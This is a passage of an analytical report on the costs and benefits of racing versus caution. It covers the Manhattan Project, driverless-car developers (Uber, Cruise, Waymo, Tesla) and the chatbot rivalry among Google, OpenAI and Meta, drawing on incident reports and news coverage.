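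Construction began before the science was settled. On November 12, 1942, the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants and build at full scale, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December 2. Groves had already warned a contractor to expect work on the electromagnetic plant before everyone involved had agreed to build it, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Early planning for construction of Y-12*.

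This haste nearly wasted the plutonium plant. The planned bomb was a gun-type design, which fired one piece of material into another. In 1944, with the Hanford reactors under construction, scientists found that reactor-made plutonium would start its chain reaction too early in this design. They switched to implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Ord suspects they might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the problem. They would then have had only the uranium route, which cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

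Even this project abandoned a good method, the centrifuge, too soon. After the war, small teams built centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, using engineering techniques that already existed during the war. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design early and then only adjusted it. More cycles would not have helped them much, because the basic design needed rethinking.

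The scientists tested the plutonium bomb once, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in an explosion code-named Trinity. They were so confident in the simpler uranium bomb that they never tested it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

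Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, was the first to calculate that the reaction was extremely unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so the physicists could not rule out the reaction by experiment.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and deliberately overstated how easily nitrogen would fuse. The losses were always greater. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose and reached about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. An atomic bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. They concluded that the reaction was unlikely to spread, but wanted more research because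 the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Experiments in the 1950s found that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

The participants later gave different accounts of how sure they had been. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had been willing to accept a very small risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives Compton's limit as three chances in a million, and Horgan gives the estimate as slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton. The 1946 report contains no such probability, so the figure is poor evidence of what the calculations showed.

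Ord objects that the chance of an error in the calculation could easily have been larger than the risk it seemed to show. In 1954 many scientists at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because one form of lithium contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. An overlooked reaction could also have made the atmosphere calculation wrong. The large temperature gap makes Bethe's confidence reasonable, but wartime secrecy meant that no outsider could check his work. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis, which would have required few resources.

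### Racing a program that had stalled

In June 1942 Compton warned that Germany might start dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) shows in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. That same month, Germany decided against a crash program. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

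The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German scientists had discovered fission in 1938, and in April 1942 they took a key step toward a working reactor three months before the Americans. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have paid for a large program. But many of its best physicists had fled the Nazis, and those who remained wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. They relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

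By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. It could easily track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test.

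A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported Germany's decision as early as 1942. That claim comes from a 1986 book whose evidence is thin, according to *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*.

The United States spent about half the program's money in 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion. Groves reasonably argued that failing to find a German bomb project did not prove there wasn't one. But Wellerstein describes a gradual shift in the program's purpose, from deterring a German bomb to building a weapon for use against Japan, which had no bomb of its own. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after it became clear that Germany was no longer a rival.

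### How the Soviet Union caught up

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb, just over four years after Trinity. Groves had expected the Soviets to take as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had predicted three or four years. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

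Spies helped the Soviet program a great deal. In 1943, when it had only about 20 scientists, spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had dismissed such a reactor because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows its neutrons. They soon found that spacing lumps of uranium apart worked better. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

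Even so, Ord reports that historians usually credit the spying with saving the Soviets only one or two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951.

Knowing that a bomb would work was also valuable, and the United States could not keep that secret after Hiroshima. Before then, a government might have spent a fortune on a bomb and got nothing. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its program immediately after the bombing. Three days after Nagasaki, the Americans published an official account of the project, partly to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. One sentence mentioned a problem that could shut down reactors, and a later edition omitted that sentence. Soviet readers compared the two and realized that the problem must be important.

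The United States and Britain also tried to control the supply of uranium, and by the end of the war they had about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. But low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control, and the Soviet Union seized uranium in Germany, which brought forward its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

The United States did not extend its lead with the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first full design in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

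### Why the monopoly did not become control

A decisive strategic advantage would have let the United States stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Some Americans wanted to do that. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the implosion bomb, favored a preventive attack. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to put the weapon under international control and for several years argued that the West should threaten war if the Soviet Union refused.

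They reasoned that the monopoly would end soon, and that a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than a war against a country without bombs. Niels Bohr also expected the monopoly to end soon, but in 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill refused. The Soviets were already learning the secrets from spies, so telling them would have given away little, though it might not have prevented the Cold War.

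In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections and controls were in place, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Accepting the plan would have required the Soviets to abandon their program while the United States still had its bombs and knew how to make more.

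The United States would have struggled to carry out nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. It had only 13 bombs in July 1947 and 50 a year later, none of them kept assembled, and only about 30 aircraft able to drop them. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a US military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

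The monopoly did not give the United States much control over Soviet behavior either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year in 1948 and 1949, and the Americans flew in supplies. In 1950, after the Soviet test, President Truman's advisers considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because they thought most Americans would find it morally unacceptable.

Being first therefore gave the United States a powerful weapon, but not lasting control. An AI system might give its owner more power, because the owner could copy it in hours, whereas each bomb took weeks to produce in enormous plants. But a country that led in AI would still have to decide whether to attack a rival that was catching up, and it might be as unwilling as the United States was.

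### Whether the race was a mistake

The best defense of the Manhattan Project is what its founders knew. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees from the Nazis whose 1940 memorandum started the British program. They thought the only effective answer to a German bomb would be to have one too. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had probably had it too. Ord thinks racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from having the only bomb, even though signs of the American program slightly accelerated the German one.

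The case against the Manhattan Project is that the Allies were racing a rival that had dropped out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) calls this sprint mistaken but accepts that the scientists were right to begin it. The project did not deter Hitler, who had no bomb to use, and it gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. Albert Einstein, who signed the letter urging Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. The article borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming, a buildup poorly matched to the dangers a state faces.

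Both views can be right about different years. In 1942 the Allies knew too little to assume that Germany would fail. By 1944 they had good reason to think it had failed, so the threat of a German bomb was no longer a strong reason to work at full speed. Stopping might only have delayed nuclear weapons, though. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in more than one country at about the same time.

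Better intelligence would have cost little compared with the project. Groves didn't set up a group to study the enemy's work until late 1943. Earlier that year, some of his scientists began planning how to poison food with radioactive material, largely because they feared Germany might do it first. They stopped when further analysis made a German attack seem unlikely. But knowing more about a rival can also intensify a race. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own program if it had understood the American one in 1942.

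American leaders made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, although Army and Navy analysts doubted the threat. In 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40. The government kept the numbers secret for years, so most of the public continued to believe that the United States was behind.

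## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Driverless car companies all test on public streets, so they know more about their rivals than the builders of the atomic bomb did. These tests also endanger people who never agreed to take part. Uber and Cruise expanded quickly, and both abandoned the business after a serious crash. Waymo, which began as a Google project, expanded slowly and now leads the American market. Tesla is trying to catch up, using software it developed on its customers' cars.

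### Uber and the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel, but software was driving. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

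The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software, which Uber hadn't designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was about 240 feet away, far enough to stop within the limits Uber had set on its braking. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

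The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking, and it expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. But the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and Uber hadn't programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

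The car, a Volvo, had built-in emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the others. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that equipment already in the car could have saved her.

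That left the operator, who was looking down at a phone that had been streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had originally put two people in each car but switched to one in the fall of 2017, which let it run more cars. Managers rarely checked the videos of their operators, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division.

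More driving would not have helped Uber much. Its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber could have learned of the problem from its operators without a crash. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep its tracking records and to brake as hard as possible even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

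Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. Two years later it agreed to transfer its driverless-car unit to Aurora, another driverless-vehicle developer, and invest $400 million in it. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) blame the crash for the shutdown of Uber's program. The crash surely did lasting damage, but the unit was also losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business.

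### Cruise and the missing part of the story

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and later told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, when Cruise was already expanding to other cities, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire truck, and the company halved its San Francisco fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

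On October 2, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car then hit her, which Cruise said was unavoidable. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise was responsible for the dragging, which probably made her injuries worse, but not for the original crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

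Cruise intended to show regulators the full video, but connection problems prevented some of them from seeing it. Its staff never told them that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to a law firm's report quoted in Fortune (2024). Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete version to shift the blame to the human driver.

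The law firm Cruise had hired found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). That finding now looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis* attributes the suspension to the incomplete disclosure. But the DMV also said the cars were unsafe, so Cruise might have temporarily lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything. The concealment made it much harder to get them back. Regulators had less reason to believe Cruise when it said it had solved the problem, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, as Smart Cities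 Dive reported.

Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024 but never again carried passengers without them. That December, General Motors stopped funding driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise would have faced high costs anyway, but it had lost more than a year while Waymo kept expanding.

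### Waymo's slow expansion

Waymo started in 2009 and took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars there drove 74,000 miles without a human driver that year and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo used a staged release, adding other cities gradually. By late 2026 it served 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

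The table below combines mileage from Waymo with results from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

| City | Public driverless service began | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Crash rate compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92 million | 76% lower |
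| San Francisco | 2022 | 82 million | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67 million | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2024 | 21 million | 4% higher, based on a small sample |

Across the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower. A simple count of reported crashes would have been unfair to Waymo because, for most of that period, developers had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. People report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues, who did the research for the IIHS, therefore read 736 crash reports from several developers and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22 percent of the cases.

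Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers had about 4 per million on similar roads in the same areas. Judging the reports is subjective, but only a large error could close that gap.

In its own analysis of 271 million miles, Waymo estimates that it had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had, or 95 percent fewer. That implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo also estimates that it had 841 fewer crashes with any injury (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared Waymo with people driving the same types of vehicle on the same types of road.

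These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets. But that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the advantage over a careful, sober driver is smaller. Waymo designed its comparison for surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways. It also can't show how many lives they have saved, because Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death and 271 million miles is too few to measure a difference.

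### Waymo's recurring faults

Some of Waymo's corrections have failed. In November 2025 it updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A year later, federal regulators began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating.

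Construction zones caused more trouble. After several incidents in May 2026, California restricted Waymo's freeway driving and Waymo took corrective steps (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). But between October 1 and November 9, its cars had another 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

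The DMV called the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November, it was still working on a fix for one of the two problems. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

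Staged release limited the damage to Waymo's business. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo could therefore stop using freeways and continue serving city streets. The DMV left the rest of Waymo's permit in place, whereas it had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Regulators may trust Waymo more, but their decision was also easier because nobody had been hurt on the freeways. Even so, a careful developer that keeps running into the same fault is not learning quickly enough from its early warnings.

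### Tesla's customers as testers

Tesla sells driver-assistance software to customers and improves it with data from their cars. The drivers pay for the cars and must be ready to take over at any moment, so Tesla gets far more driving data than it could afford to collect with paid testers. Unlike SpaceX's landing tests, this method puts paying customers at risk. The IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Uber's operator had the same problem, even though supervising the car was her job.

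*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use. That is more than twice as many as a year earlier. Part of the increase presumably reflects more driving with the software, so the count alone doesn't show that the software became less safe.

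Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a safety monitor in each. It began removing the monitors in January 2026. By July the cars had driven 380,000 miles without them, with "zero notable incidents", according to Tesla's AI chief (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that this total had passed one million miles by early September. Tesla announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, but didn't say how many were driven with a monitor. A crowdsourced tracker puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars, most of them in Texas and Florida.

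In federal reports, Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026. Of these, 24 involved cars without safety monitors, including one that put someone in the hospital. The Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of those crashes happened on driverless trips at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with drivers aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

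### Comparing Tesla with Waymo

Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. That rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 1.3, which counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes met that standard, the same share as Waymo's, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, better than the human rate of 4. If all of them did, its rate would be three times the human rate. The true share is probably above 22 percent, because in June 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts.

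The two companies also drive in different places, and Tesla doesn't regularly publish its driverless mileage. When a monitor is in the car, the car's record reflects the monitor's skill as well as the software's. According to Motorhead, five Tesla robotaxis crashed while a remote employee was driving them, mostly after the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Tesla's reports still listed the automated system as engaged. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

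Tesla's robotaxi may well be safe, but the company hasn't published enough to show it. Waymo's openness has given it a commercial advantage, since it was the only developer for which the IIHS could calculate a crash rate. That evidence should help when Waymo asks a new city for permission to operate. Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, but it has grown in states with fewer restrictions, so Waymo's hard-won California permit only partly protects it from competition.

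### Caution, money or an early start

Waymo had advantages besides caution. It started six years before Uber's unit, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet, funded it for about a decade before it took outside investment. A startup that needed revenue after three years could not have followed the same plan.

The most plausible explanation for Waymo's lead is that patient funding let it be cautious, and caution kept it from losing its permits while its rivals lost theirs. Money alone doesn't explain the lead, because General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. An early start doesn't either, since Golder and Tellis found that pioneers usually lose their lead. Luck may also have helped, because Waymo never had a crash quite like the one that ended Cruise's service. Four companies are too few to separate these causes.

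### What Waymo's slowness cost

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, its delays left people exposed to crashes it could have prevented. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week, it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or about 45 a year. Reaching that scale a year earlier would have prevented about 45 more, if the cars had been as safe then as they are now.

The potential loss of life is much larger at a national scale. Road crashes killed 36,560 Americans in 2018, according to NTSB testimony. If driverless cars did 1 percent of the country's driving and were half as deadly as human drivers, they would save about 180 lives a year. The head of the GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

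This is a good argument for expanding a service that has already proved safe, but a weaker one for having launched it sooner. Waymo spent some of the years between 2015 and 2026 making its cars safer. A rushed launch can also delay the benefits, as happened when Cruise's cars disappeared from San Francisco. Waymo would still have needed more cars, money and permits to grow faster.

Waymo probably lost some early revenue by moving slowly, but few customers, because Uber and Cruise left the market before they could take many. Competition from Tesla could make further delays more harmful. Tesla drove its first 10 million robotaxi miles in about a year and a half, although it started with much better computers and AI than Waymo had in 2009.

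## Chatbots: OpenAI's early launch and Google's delay

Waymo lost few customers by starting slowly, but Google, also an Alphabet company, fared worse with chatbots. It had a working chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but didn't release it to the public. ChatGPT became the world's most popular chatbot and still was in late 2026. However, Google held back only partly because of safety, and it later closed much of the gap with OpenAI.

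### What Google had and why it held back

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that weighs how each word in a passage relates to the others. Nearly all large language models use it, including OpenAI's. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, later joined a chatbot project that another Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, had started on the side. The team called the chatbot Meena, then gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

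Google's leaders repeatedly refused to release the chatbot, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The team proposed a limited release of Meena, similar to OpenAI's release of GPT-2. A former product manager said the leaders refused because Meena fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer then tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but would not demonstrate it publicly.

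In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. He later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google, but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left late that year and founded the startup Character.AI. Gizmodo noted that Google let the public try LaMDA in a few tightly controlled demonstrations in August 2022.

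Some of Google's reasons for waiting did concern safety. LaMDA could produce harmful or biased replies, and employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that training on human ratings made the chatbot's replies much safer, but not nearly as safe as replies written by people they paid. They also trained LaMDA to check its claims with a search tool. Even then, known sources supported only 73 percent of the replies that made claims about the world.

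False answers can be a safety problem, for example when someone follows bad medical advice. They were also a commercial problem for Google, because people trusted its search engine to be right. At a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, cited the "reputational risk" to a company of its size, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean joked that a chatbot might say elephants lay the largest eggs, according to Newsio (2022).

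Google also had commercial reasons for delay, unrelated to safety. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and Google's executives did not want to put that income at risk. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links, including the ones advertisers pay for. It could also anger publishers, who depend on Google for visitors. Lieberman and Montgomery observed that pioneers that earn a lot from an old product may have good reason to be slow with a new one.

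Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. A Google spokesman said the company had held the chatbot back for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is a long way from a product reliable and safe enough for daily use. But Google had so much advertising revenue at stake that it is a poor example of a company that lost its lead because it cared about safety.

### An old model with a new interface

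ChatGPT was only a small technical advance on OpenAI's earlier products. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, and used the scores to improve the chatbot. OpenAI had made InstructGPT, released in January 2022, in almost the same way.

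Software developers had been able to use similar models for almost a year through OpenAI's API, an interface that connects a model to other programs. OpenAI's researchers told Heaven (2023), for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that ChatGPT did not score much higher than those models on standard tests. But it was better at working out what people wanted, and anyone could talk to it on a free website.

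OpenAI thought the release would add little risk because similar models were already available. Employees and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, and the faults they found also existed in GPT-3.5. In limited tests, ChatGPT seemed slightly safer and more factual than other models, and OpenAI released it on that basis. The comparison did not account for how many more people would use ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems critical.

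The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4 before releasing a chatbot but worried that a rival would release one first. The company did not expect a hit. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023).

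ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years (ITIF, 2023).

OpenAI therefore gained its advantage partly by luck, but it had also made a low-risk bet. If nobody had liked ChatGPT, the company would have lost little, since it had described the product as a research preview and had no search business to protect. The same experiment would have been riskier for Google, which did have a search business to protect.

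### Google's hurried response

In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. An internal memo told one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023). On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

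In Google's first promotion of Bard, the chatbot claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had done so in 2004. On February 8, after Reuters pointed out the mistake, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 percent, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Google could have caught the error by checking the advertisement, without months of testing.

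Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but its shares did not fall in the same way. This supports Pichai and Dean's view that mistakes would be especially damaging to Google. But investors were probably also reacting to the risk that Google would lose its dominance in search, and Alphabet's shares recovered within a few months.

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Some employees objected that Google had lowered the test scores it required of experimental AI products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. In April, Pichai said nobody in the field had yet stopped models from making things up (Murray, 2023). That month Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.

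In February 2024 Google renamed Bard to Gemini, after the models it now used, and added an image generator. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of black and Asian people in uniform. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where this made no sense. Google then stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for about six months. Testers could probably have found this fault in an afternoon by asking for historical scenes.

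In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. One summary repeated an old Reddit joke that suggested putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. Another repeated a satirical article's recommendation to eat a small rock every day. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google's search business, said almost nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat. Testing would have had trouble finding these errors because they appeared only when millions of people tried unusual searches.

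These failures were embarrassing but reversible. Google restricted its use of satire and forum posts, and showed the summaries for fewer searches. By mid-2025, AI Overviews had about 2 billion monthly users.

### Gemini's recovery and OpenAI's code red

In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of the leaders of the Gemini project. The two men had left because Google would not release their chatbot, so the payment is one of the clearest costs of Google's delay.

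In March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Gemini 3, which Google trained on its own chips and released that November, beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests. The Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 750 million in February 2026, according to *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026).

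In early December 2025, three years after Google's "code red," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one too. He told employees to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to put off other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared.

It is hard to tell how much the code red helped. Gemini's share of web visits to AI chatbots kept growing until about May 2026, when it was 27.8 percent, then fell to 24.2 percent by October. ChatGPT's share began to recover slightly in April. A few weeks of urgent work in December might have contributed to the recovery, but OpenAI also released several new models between December and April.

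### Llama 4 and the wrong scoreboard

Meta's Llama 4 shows that a company gains little by moving quickly if it misjudges its own progress. Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday, April 5, 2025. It said an experimental version of the larger one, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

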